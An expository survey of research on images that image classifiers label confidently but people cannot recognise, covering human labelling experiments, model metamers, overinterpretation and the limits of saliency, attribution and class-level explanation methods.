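In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its label for each image. They ran eight online experiments, the first seven with 200 people each and the last with 400. They left out people who quit early or who typically answered in less than a second.

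The first four experiments used 48 of the CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. In the first, participants chose between AlexNet's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 images. The second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's own second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. In the third, participants chose from all 48 labels. In the fourth, they chose from the same 48 but were asked "What is this?" with no mention of a machine, which made almost no difference.

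Another experiment used eight images from the pixel search, which look like coloured television static. Participants saw all eight at once, along with a label and five photographs of that class, and chose the image that fitted best. They did better than chance on every image. Zhou and Firestone note that each image has a small shape in it, often near the centre, that is visible on a very close look. Accuracy rose over the eight trials. Zhou and Firestone attribute this to growing familiarity, but some participants may have worked by elimination, since the same images stayed on the screen.

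The remaining experiments used adversarial examples: altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects, such as an orange whose surface texture makes a network label it "power drill".

### How strong the agreement was

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance, which was between 81% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant matched it:

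| Images and task | People analysed | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, random second label | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN, AlexNet's top two labels | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN, 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
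| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects, two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the tasks with 48 labels, where random guessing gives an average of one match in 48 images. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Random guessing produces two or more matches 26% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time, so 45% of participants would count as agreeing with AlexNet if they all guessed at random. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched AlexNet on half of the images.

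Dujmović and colleagues accept that the original method can show that agreement is better than chance, but object that it shows little about how much agreement there is. They also found that agreement varied widely between images. Participants easily named one picture that looked like a chain-link fence, but for 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. AlexNet's label was the most popular human choice for only about a quarter of the images, and on average it ranked ninth or tenth.

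### Choosing a label and recognising an object

A person can pick the right label from a short list without recognising anything in the image. Suppose someone sees only that an image is round and golden, and that this fits 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally well. If they choose between the classifier's label and a random one, the random label usually doesn't fit, so they pick the classifier's label 97.5% of the time. With all 1,000 labels to choose from, they pick it only 2% of the time. If they choose between the classifier's label and three others for round, golden things, they pick it 25% of the time, the same as guessing at random.

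A calculation of this kind can reproduce the measured figures for the CPPN images. Suppose participants recognised three of the 48 images, and for each of the others ruled out 21 of the 47 wrong labels and guessed among the options that remained. They would pick AlexNet's label 74% of the time from two options and 9.7% of the time from 48. Other assumptions would also fit, but people could have produced these results without recognising more than a handful of the images.

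Dujmović and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects agreement between people and AlexNet. They showed 100 people ten of the 48 images, each with AlexNet's label and three others drawn at random. For another 100 people, the other three labels each shared some visible feature with the image. For example, AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement was 49.8% with the random labels and 28.5% with the similar ones (chance is 25%). AlexNet had given its own label more than 99% confidence when all of these alternatives were available to it. The team picked the similar labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not typical. But people would easily pick "volcano" from the same four labels if shown a clear photograph of one.

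Zhou and Firestone concede that their participants probably didn't recognise most of the images spontaneously. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog although nobody takes it for one. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and its output can't show this difference, so the label "bagel" may only mean that "bagel" is the closest word on the list. They add that softmax could also turn their participants' votes into a high confidence.

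Softmax can exaggerate a label's lead, which is a good explanation for images where people most often chose the same label as the classifier. But softmax never changes which label is ahead, so it doesn't explain the 36 of 48 CPPN images where people most often chose a different label.

### Different images for the same class

Agreement also depends on which image represents a class. The evolutionary search had produced five CPPN images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, such as a penguin or a baseball. They then showed new participants either only the best or only the worst images, with four labels to choose from for each image. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both.

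Participants choosing from ten labels agreed with the network on about 26% of the images made for ImageNet networks. For images made for a digit classifier, they agreed on barely more than 10% of the CPPN images and did no better than chance on images from the pixel search.

The team then made its own static by gradient search, starting from random pixels and continuing until AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled the image with more than 99% confidence. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time, along with photographs of the class, and asked which one contained the object. The participants did no better than chance, and no image drew significantly more correct answers than guessing would. This is the clearest evidence that a superlevel set can contain images in which people see no trace of the class, even when they know what to look for. It also limits what can be concluded from the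 earlier result on evolved static, because the two kinds of static look alike at first glance but only the evolved kind gave people any clue to the class.

In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Participants did better than chance with random alternatives. With alternatives based on what other people had said the images looked like, they did slightly worse than chance. These images do have features that people can name, but the names often belong to another class. (The team had removed images that simply showed the class, which lowers agreement somewhat.)

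All these tasks force people to pick something, but *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) let them give every class a probability of zero. The team altered random noise until two networks confidently assigned it to different classes. For each image, 30 people rated the probability that it contained each of the ten digits. Another 60 people rated small CIFAR-10 style pictures in the same way. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people. One of the digit networks had also been trained on varied non-digits, but it still classified such images as digits. When one of the two networks was a generative classifier for digits, the image nearly always showed a digit that people could read, usually the one the generative classifier had assigned.

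### Metamers and the level set

Choosing images by their final label doesn't show where in the network the difference from human vision arises. Psychologists call two physically different stimuli metamers if people cannot tell them apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to networks. A model metamer of a photograph is another image that produces the same values at a chosen layer.

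An exact metamer always has the same confidence as the original. Let g(x) be the list of values at the chosen layer and h the calculation that the remaining layers perform, so that the classifier is f(x) = h(g(x)). If g(x′) = g(x), then

f(x′) = h(g(x′)) = h(g(x)) = f(x)

x′ and x therefore have the same class probabilities, so they are in the same level set. The argument works only if every later layer depends on the image only through g(x). Some networks have connections that skip layers, so Feather and colleagues match such networks only where all the branches have joined.

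The same reasoning shows that an exact match at one layer is also an exact match at every later one. Let M_k be the set of all exact metamers of a photograph at layer k. Then

M₁ ⊆ M₂ ⊆ … ⊆ L(p, j)

where p is the photograph's confidence in class j. The sets can only grow from layer to layer, and the level set contains them all. It usually contains other images too. In the two-pixel "edge" classifier, the hidden layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). For the image (0.9, 0.1) these values are 0.8 and 0, and every image on the segment from (0.8, 0) to (1, 0.2) shares them. The mirror image (0.1, 0.9) has the same confidence but the values 0 and 0.8, so it belongs to the level set without being a metamer at that layer.

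In practice the match is only approximate. If every logit is within δ of the original's, the odds p/(1 − p) change by a factor of at most e^(2δ). With δ = 0.5, a confidence of 0.99 could become anything from 0.973 to 0.996. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its values matched the photograph's far more closely than the values of random pairs of images match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

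### Recognition layer by layer

To make a metamer, the team started from random noise and adjusted the pixels in 24,000 steps to bring the image's values at the chosen layer closer to the photograph's. They did this for 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as "bear", "clock" and "truck". Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Someone guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, while people get close to 90% right on the original photographs. The analysis included 270 people over 12 experiments.

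Metamers from the early layers look much like the original photograph, and people recognised them. Recognition fell as the team matched later layers. How far it fell depended on the training and design of the network:

| Networks | Human recognition of metamers from late layers |
|---|---|
| Five standard ImageNet networks | Near chance at the last layers |
| Five networks trained on larger collections | Near chance at the last layers |
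| Four networks trained without labels | Close to chance at the last layers, sometimes better in the middle |
| Two networks trained to rely less on texture | No better than the standard versions |
| Five adversarially trained networks | Clearly better, but still below natural images |
| AlexNet with smoother downsampling | Much better in the middle, little better at the end |

Many of the late metamers look like noise. When people labelled those from standard networks, their errors showed no reliable pattern. By contrast, people reliably saw a few possible classes in the orange curve, even if they couldn't decide between them.

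Every version of adversarial training the team tried made the metamers more recognisable to people, whereas adding random changes of the same size to the training images did not have the same effect. However, across 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network resisted adversarial examples did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were.

The search method also affects these results. It starts from noise and does nothing to make the image look natural, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample all metamers evenly. When they added a penalty for rough textures, people recognised more of AlexNet's metamers, but still fewer than those of an adversarially trained network. The experiments prove that photographs share nearly all their late-layer values with images that people can't recognise, but don't measure what proportion of metamers is unrecognisable.

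### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. The others generally failed to label metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 correctly, but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 network-layer combinations, the metamers that other networks labelled correctly were largely those that people recognised. The team concludes that much of what a late layer discards is specific to that network, and that the task doesn't require discarding it.

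*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable, and reports that images matched to the late layers of several convolutional networks at once can look natural and recognisable. A shared label is not enough to produce this effect. In the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, people still found it hard to identify images that fooled nine of ten networks. Matching a layer constrains an image more than matching a label does, because the image has to reproduce thousands of values instead of just getting one of 1,000 labels.

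Each person might also have private metamers that look like noise to everybody else. Feather and colleagues could not rule this out, because making a metamer requires access to the values inside the system. They think such private metamers are unlikely to be a general property of recognition, since changes in training and design reduced the effect in networks. *MAME* (2025) has since explored human metamers directly, by generating images during the experiment and adjusting them according to whether the participant can tell them apart from a reference image. This tests whether people see a difference, but not whether they would put two visibly different images in the same class.

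### Images that people label confidently and differently

The most recent experiment with people uses images that contain object-like shapes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided fooling images because a classifier's confidence on a meaningless pattern is little evidence of how it separates, say, lions from golden retrievers. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, for pictures that one network assigned to one class and another network assigned to a different class. All four networks in the search were adversarially trained. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes, and 60 people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

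Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices about the images aimed at it, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' four figures had to average about 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and every human answer matched exactly one of them. The finding is that no network agreed with people clearly more often than another. In a simulation, a network with human-like class boundaries reached about 86%. Even where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time.

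A fairer estimate comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the images. Their labels matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two participants. So for these networks, too, the images assigned to a class include some that people clearly see as something else. No newer study appears to include human labels for fooling images made for the classifiers of 2025 or 2026.

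### Words for what the images share

A verbal description of a superlevel set is useful if someone can apply it to new images and predict which ones belong. The labelling experiments in effect test the simplest description, the class name. It works for the chain-link fence. In many other CPPN images, a viewer can describe a fragment, such as a grid of rectangles for "computer keyboard" or red stitching for "baseball", but the fragment rarely singles out the class. For example, "a glowing orange curve" is a fair description of the "volcano" image, but it fits a lighter or a table lamp just as well.

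People cannot name any recognisable fragment in the gradient-made static or in many late metamers. They can say that an image is grainy or colourful, but so is the static for every other class. Knowing the class and seeing photographs of it did not help participants find the right image. Words like "wing", "handle" and "stripe" describe objects and their parts, so they apply only to images in the set where such parts are visible.

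*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, and that people need precise new words for machines' concepts. In their demonstrations, Hewitt and colleagues taught language models new words for the length and diversity of an answer. A person can check both by reading. Someone could also coin a word for whatever makes ResNet-18 label a frame of static "goose", but people couldn't tell by looking whether the word applied to another frame, and would have to run the network to find out. The word might also be useless for other classifiers, since a pattern that one network responds to often has no effect on another.

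## What an explanation of one prediction says about other images

Most published methods for explaining why a network labelled a photograph "goose" produce an instance-level explanation, which concerns that photograph alone. An example is a map that highlights the beak and neck. Such a map does not establish a rule about all the images that the network labels "goose", because the same explanation can fit two networks that assign the label to very different sets of images.

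### What the methods compute

The simplest saliency maps colour each pixel by the gradient of the confidence. For the two-pixel "edge" classifier, this gradient is (0.049, −0.049) at (0.9, 0.1), so brightening the left pixel slightly raises the confidence in "edge", and brightening the right one lowers it at the same rate. The explanation is "brighter on the left, darker on the right".

Other methods run the classifier on altered copies of the image. LIME divides the image into patches called superpixels, blanks random combinations of them and fits a simple formula g to the outputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) writes LIME's goal as minimising L(g) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g's outputs are from the classifier's on the altered copies and Ω measures how complicated g is. SHAP, which comes from game theory, adds the features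 of the image one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average change in output it causes.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods have the same structure. Each fits a linear formula to the classifier on some collection of altered copies, and the methods differ only in the copies they use and in how they measure the fit. Six of the eight are:

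| Method | Altered copies of the image | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed noise added | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All values multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | One feature blanked at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random combinations of features blanked | Outputs |
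| KernelSHAP | The same, with different weights for the combinations | Outputs |

Two kinds of explanation work without fitting a formula. A counterfactual is a small change to the image that gives it a different label. For (0.9, 0.1), the smallest such change ends just past (0.75, 0.25), where the pixels differ by 0.5 and any smaller difference gives the label "flat". A sufficient subset is a group of pixels that is enough on its own to determine the label, though the definition of "enough" varies between methods.

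### Two classifiers with one explanation

If two classifiers give the same outputs on every image an explanation method uses, and on all images very close to those, the method returns the same explanation for both. If their superlevel sets differ elsewhere, we cannot tell from the explanation which set belongs to the classifier being explained.

The "edge" classifier has such a twin:

f₂(x₁, x₂) = sigmoid(20(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5))

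The twin differs from the original only in lacking the absolute value. The two classifiers agree on every image whose left pixel is at least as bright as its right one, which is half of the square. At (0.9, 0.1) they have the same confidence, gradient and nearest counterfactual. At the mirror image (0.1, 0.9), the original's confidence in "edge" is 0.9975 and the twin's is about 5 × 10⁻¹². For a threshold of 0.9975, the original's superlevel set is two triangles and the twin's is one.

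Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily help. The twin is the original network without the connection from the hidden unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) to the output. At (0.9, 0.1) this unit outputs zero, so the connection contributes nothing to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for convolutional networks, multiplies the values of inner units by their effect on the output. Such a product is zero for this hidden unit, with or without the connection.

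The gradient of the "edge" logit holds beyond the immediate surroundings of the image, because it is the same throughout a linear region that fills half the square. But it doesn't show where that region ends. An exact nearest counterfactual also covers other images. If (0.75, 0.25) is the nearest image to (0.9, 0.1) with a different label, then all images within a distance of 0.21 from (0.9, 0.1) are labelled "edge". Like a certificate for a ball around one image, this doesn't cover images outside the ball.

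Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise the argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it makes the space of classifiers that could have produced it less complex. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if all we know about the classifier is that it is a differentiable function, and SHAP is not informative if all we know is that it is a decision tree. The results change under stronger assumptions about the classifier, and the team derives conditions under which each kind of explanation becomes informative.

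One could also collect explanations for many images. Two are enough for the "edge" classifier, because the gradient at (0.1, 0.9) points the opposite way and reveals the second triangle. But someone has to think of asking for the explanation at (0.1, 0.9), and a network with 10^30 linear regions may need as many explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study a related problem, in which users pool the predictions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. They prove that a successful check can take an extremely large number of queries when the inputs have many dimensions, and that a key factor is how local the explanations are.

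### Altered images far from the original

LIME and SHAP are not strictly local, because they also run the classifier on images far from the photograph, such as one with half its patches blanked. Whether this helps depends on which images they use. If SHAP replaces missing pixels with black, it runs the two-pixel classifiers on four images: (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, 0). One of these, (0, 0.1), lies in the half of the square where the classifiers differ. The resulting SHAP values are 0.9984 for the left pixel and −0.0009 for the right in the original, and 0.9986 and −0.0011 in the twin. These differences of 0.0002 are too small for anyone to infer a second triangle from them.

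A different replacement image would reveal the difference. The SHAP values always add up to the confidence for the image minus the confidence for the replacement. With the mirror image (0.1, 0.9) as the replacement, the sum is 0 for the original and 0.9975 for the twin. But this calculation requires running the classifier on the mirror image, and the resulting confidence is enough to show the difference without SHAP.

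LIME can make few altered copies of a photograph compared with the number of possible images. With 50 superpixels, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, ways to blank some of them, and every result is the same photograph with parts blanked out. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for a sufficiently smooth classifier, LIME's number for each superpixel is roughly the sum of the classifier's derivatives over its pixels. LIME's result for such a classifier is therefore close to that of a local method. For complicated functions, derivatives at the photograph alone can be a poor guide, because they change between the photograph and the blanked image.

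Han and colleagues prove that no choice of copies works everywhere. Let d be the largest error of the best simple formula over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. For the "edge" classifier, the linear formula 20(x₁ − x₂) − 10 matches the "edge" logit exactly in half the square. The best linear formula for the whole square is the constant 0, which is wrong by at most 10, so d = 10. At (0, 1) the first formula gives −30 and the classifier gives 10, an error of 40. The theorem sets no limit on explanations when d = 0, which means that the classifier itself is as simple as the explanation, as with a linear classifier, which can be recovered in full from one neighbourhood.

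### The impossibility theorem for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask a more modest question. Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes as one feature j moves up or down by at most δ from its value in the image. Can the user tell this from the feature's attribution, the number that a method such as SHAP assigns to it? The theorem says no under these conditions:

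- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline, which can be a single black image or a whole collection.
- The method is linear, meaning that if f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- The baseline includes values of feature j that are more than δ away from its value in the image.
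- The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user is asking about within δ and continue in straight pieces outside. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour within δ and any attribution whatsoever, there is a model that has both. A user who relies only on the attribution to decide between two behaviours then has

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

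where the two terms are the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly in the worst case. Tossing a coin also achieves 1.

A single-feature example shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and the output is 0.9 for the image and 0.1 for the baseline. By completeness, the attribution must be 0.8, whether the output is rising at 0.5 or peaked earlier and is now falling. The attribution combines the output's behavior near the image with its behavior at the baseline, and the user sees only the total.

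The distance δ can be large or small, so the theorem covers images both close to the photograph and some way from it. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which the team proves is reliable for small enough changes. The theorem concerns the worst case over many possible models, so it doesn't show that attributions always mislead. But for one very simple family of single-variable functions, the team proves that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

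Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures) and used five methods to predict the effect of changing single pixels. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all did about as well as random guessing. On tables of data with roughly ten features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The test is hard for images because one pixel seldom matters much and people usually look at whole areas of a saliency map. But it shows that the theorem's negative conclusion is not limited to artificial examples.

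As an alternative, the team suggests running the classifier on many altered images. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and one wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With one feature, five random trials have a more than 90% chance of detecting such a move. With ten features, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. Each additional feature multiplies the number by about 2.5, and at that rate testing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would take about 10^312 trials.

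### Subsets of pixels that secure the label

A sufficient subset can apply to a very large number of other images. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) distinguishes three versions, which differ in the values the remaining pixels can take. A baseline subset keeps the label when the other pixels have one fixed value. A probabilistic subset keeps it, usually with a stated probability, when the other pixels are drawn from a chosen distribution. A robust subset keeps it for all values of the other pixels within a given range.

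Whether the left pixel of (0.9, 0.1) is a sufficient subset depends on the version of the definition. With black as the fixed value, the input becomes (0.9, 0) and the classifier outputs "edge" with a confidence of 0.9997, so the left pixel is sufficient. With white, the input becomes (0.9, 1) and the classifier outputs "flat" with the same confidence. If the right pixel is random, the label is "edge" 40% of the time. For the robust version with no limit on the right pixel, the only sufficient subset is both pixels together.

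The locality argument does not apply to a robust subset, because a proof that the subset guarantees the label must cover every way of filling in the remaining values. Suppose that 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, about 5%, guaranteed its label whatever the others were. The guarantee would cover 256^2,918, or about 10^7,027, images, most of which would look like static. The covered images would still make up only about one part in 10^371 of the input space, and the explanation would not show what happens when any of the 154 values changes.

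An accurate network is unlikely to have such a subset for ordinary photographs, because pasting the 154 values from a photograph of a ship into a photograph of a horse would then force the network to classify the result as a ship. Published methods therefore usually restrict the other pixels to a small range around their original values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) states its guarantee for images within a chosen distance of the original. If each of the 2,918 free values can change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it has five possible settings, and the number of images covered falls from 10^7,027 to about 10^2,040.

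Finding the smallest robust subset is also hard. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, a class that contains NP and is believed to be harder. The search has to check candidate subsets, and checking even one is difficult because it requires ruling out every filling that would change the label. It is easier to find a subset from which no pixel can be removed without losing robustness, although a smaller robust subset may exist elsewhere in the image. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* finds such subsets with the same kind of verifier that proves properties of collision-avoidance networks.

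### Overinterpretation

The best-known results on sufficient subsets use the baseline version. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest group of pixels that keeps a classifier confident when every other pixel is set to the dataset's average value. On CIFAR-10, their search replaces one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose replacement lowers confidence least. The pixels that remain longest count as the most important, and the team takes the smallest group of these that still gives at least 99% confidence.

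On average, this group contained less than 5% of the pixels. The images look like a few coloured specks on a plain background. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases like these, in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They also reduced every CIFAR-10 picture to the 5% of pixels that survived longest and measured the accuracy on test pictures:

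| Network | Whole pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The first three columns of figures are for networks trained on whole pictures. These networks were on average slightly more confident on the specks than on the originals. Four people who tried to classify 100 images of only the specks were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown whole pictures.

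The last column is the team's main evidence that the specks reflect real patterns in the photographs and not just miscalibrated confidence. It is not entirely convincing, because the network selected the pixels using the whole picture, with the aim of preserving its own label. The positions of the pixels could therefore reveal the label, for example if the network tended to keep pixels near the top for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships. Randomly chosen positions can't reveal the label this way, and networks trained on a random 5% still reached about 50%. A sparse set of pixels thus contains real information about the class, but perhaps less than the table suggests.

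The specks rarely worked on other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own specks with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different initial weights reached only 25.8% on them. Adversarial training did not remove the effect. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed, which fits the finding that ensembles have lower-dimensional classes. If each network relies on a different pattern, an image must contain several of these patterns for the ensemble to classify it confidently.

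On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the borders of the photograph. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

None of these subsets guarantees the label for every filling. Each test used only one filling, the average value, out of about 10^7,000 possible for a CIFAR-10 picture. If another photograph filled the remaining pixels, the label might well change, as it does for (0.9, 1). The test does prove that the speckled image itself belongs to the superlevel set. The method is in effect another search for unrecognisable images, but it removes pixels from a photograph instead of adding them to a black canvas.

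### Images that maximise a class

A class-level explanation is meant to cover all the images of a class. Feature visualisation, the oldest method of this kind, searches for an image that maximises the output of one unit in a network. If the unit is the logit of "goose", the image is supposed to show which features the network uses to recognise a goose. Nguyen and colleagues' gradient ascent was an early example. Later versions add terms that favour natural-looking images.

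Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these visualisations as it processes photographs. For each class and layer of Inception-V1, they measured how similar the unit values for a visualisation were to those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where a visualisation of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas were. Scores rose only in the last third. They also altered networks so that their visualisations showed unrelated patterns while their accuracy on photographs stayed almost the same.

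Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations don't explain how a network processes natural images. The superlevel set contains both visualisations and photographs, but they reach the same class through largely different inner values, so neither group is a good sample of the other.

The team also asks what a user could predict from a perfect visualisation. In their setup, the user knows the highest and lowest outputs of a function f and one image that produces each. If the user guesses the midpoint of those outputs for every other image, each guess is off by at most half the range. According to the theorem, no rule using this information can guarantee a smaller error if f is known only to be a neural network. The user can't even reliably tell whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or the minimum.

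The same is true of linear functions with more than one input. Both 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have a minimum of 0 at the black image and a maximum of 1 at the white one, but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. A search for the "edge" classifier's maximum ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on where it starts. A user who is shown only (1, 0) would be shown the same image for the twin.

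Visualisations also come from an extreme part of the set. Geirhos and colleagues report that visualisations usually produce much larger values in a unit than any photograph does. Images with a confidence of exactly 0.99 can have much lower logits than these visualisations and may not resemble them.

### Describing a class in words

Concept methods measure how strongly the class score responds to a concept that someone has chosen in advance, such as "stripes". *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) arranges many named attributes in a hierarchy and uses an image generator to find those that influence a classifier most. These methods can compare images that differ in a named attribute, but they can't reveal that a network responds to 600 scattered dots unless someone has included such dots among the concepts to test.

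According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the existing approach to writing a description is to take the highest-scoring images from a fixed collection and ask a language model what they have in common. If the collection is the ImageNet validation set, the description is based only on the highest-scoring of its 50,000 photographs and gives no information about other kinds of images.

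*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the collection with generated pictures. The system adjusts the words of a prompt until Stable Diffusion generates pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence, which takes about ten minutes per class. For a report, it generates 50 such pictures. A language model captions them, and a second instance of the model writes a description from the captions. For the "dog sled" class of one network, the five most active features did not include a sled.

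The developers tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 pictures for each. For classes whose main features belong to the object, about 88 of 100 pictures activated the class, compared with 86 when the prompt was just the class name. For classes with misleading features, such as a typical background, 63 pictures activated the class, compared with 43 for the class name alone. DEXTER's words therefore help most where the network relies on something other than the object.

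People who knew the biases in the training data rated DEXTER's reports on face classifiers 4.0 out of 5 on average, and the reports closely resembled those DEXTER wrote from the training photographs. This is good for detecting bias, but it suggests that the reports describe the part of the set that contains those photographs. The prompt also limits what DEXTER can find. Even ten freely chosen words from a vocabulary of 30,000, combined with 2^64 random seeds, would allow only about 10^64 pictures, and nearly all of them would look like pictures of something. Freiberger and colleagues avoided this limit by changing the inputs of Stable Diffusion's decoder directly.

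*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a language-model agent that runs experiments on vision models. SAIA proposes an attribute that a model might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and revises it, usually stopping after two to four rounds. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, a program that locates objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

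SAIA also tests its own conclusions. A language model writes prompts for two groups of pictures, for example teachers in classrooms and teachers elsewhere, and the agent checks whether the first group scores higher. This is stronger evidence than a plausible summary of the highest-scoring photographs, because the description has to predict scores on new pictures. But since the target object appears in both groups, the test can show that a classroom raises the score of a picture of a teacher, not whether an empty classroom or static would also be classified as a teacher.

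The benchmark for SAIA has the same limit. It consists of 130 models with known flaws, each combining an object detector with an attribute detector. If the object detector doesn't find the object, the model returns a low random score. Images without the object therefore score high only when the detector makes a mistake, and a method can get full marks without searching for such images.

Images that fit a description of the whole set should score high, and high-scoring images should fit the description. SAIA's self-evaluation tests the first requirement for images that a generator can draw. Testing the second requires high-scoring images found without using the description. Bayes-TrEx could find plausible ones, and a hill climb could produce white canvases with a few hundred coloured dots, although every search method finds some kinds of image more readily than others. "A goose on grass near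 water" might fit the plausible images, but it would not fit the dotted canvases.
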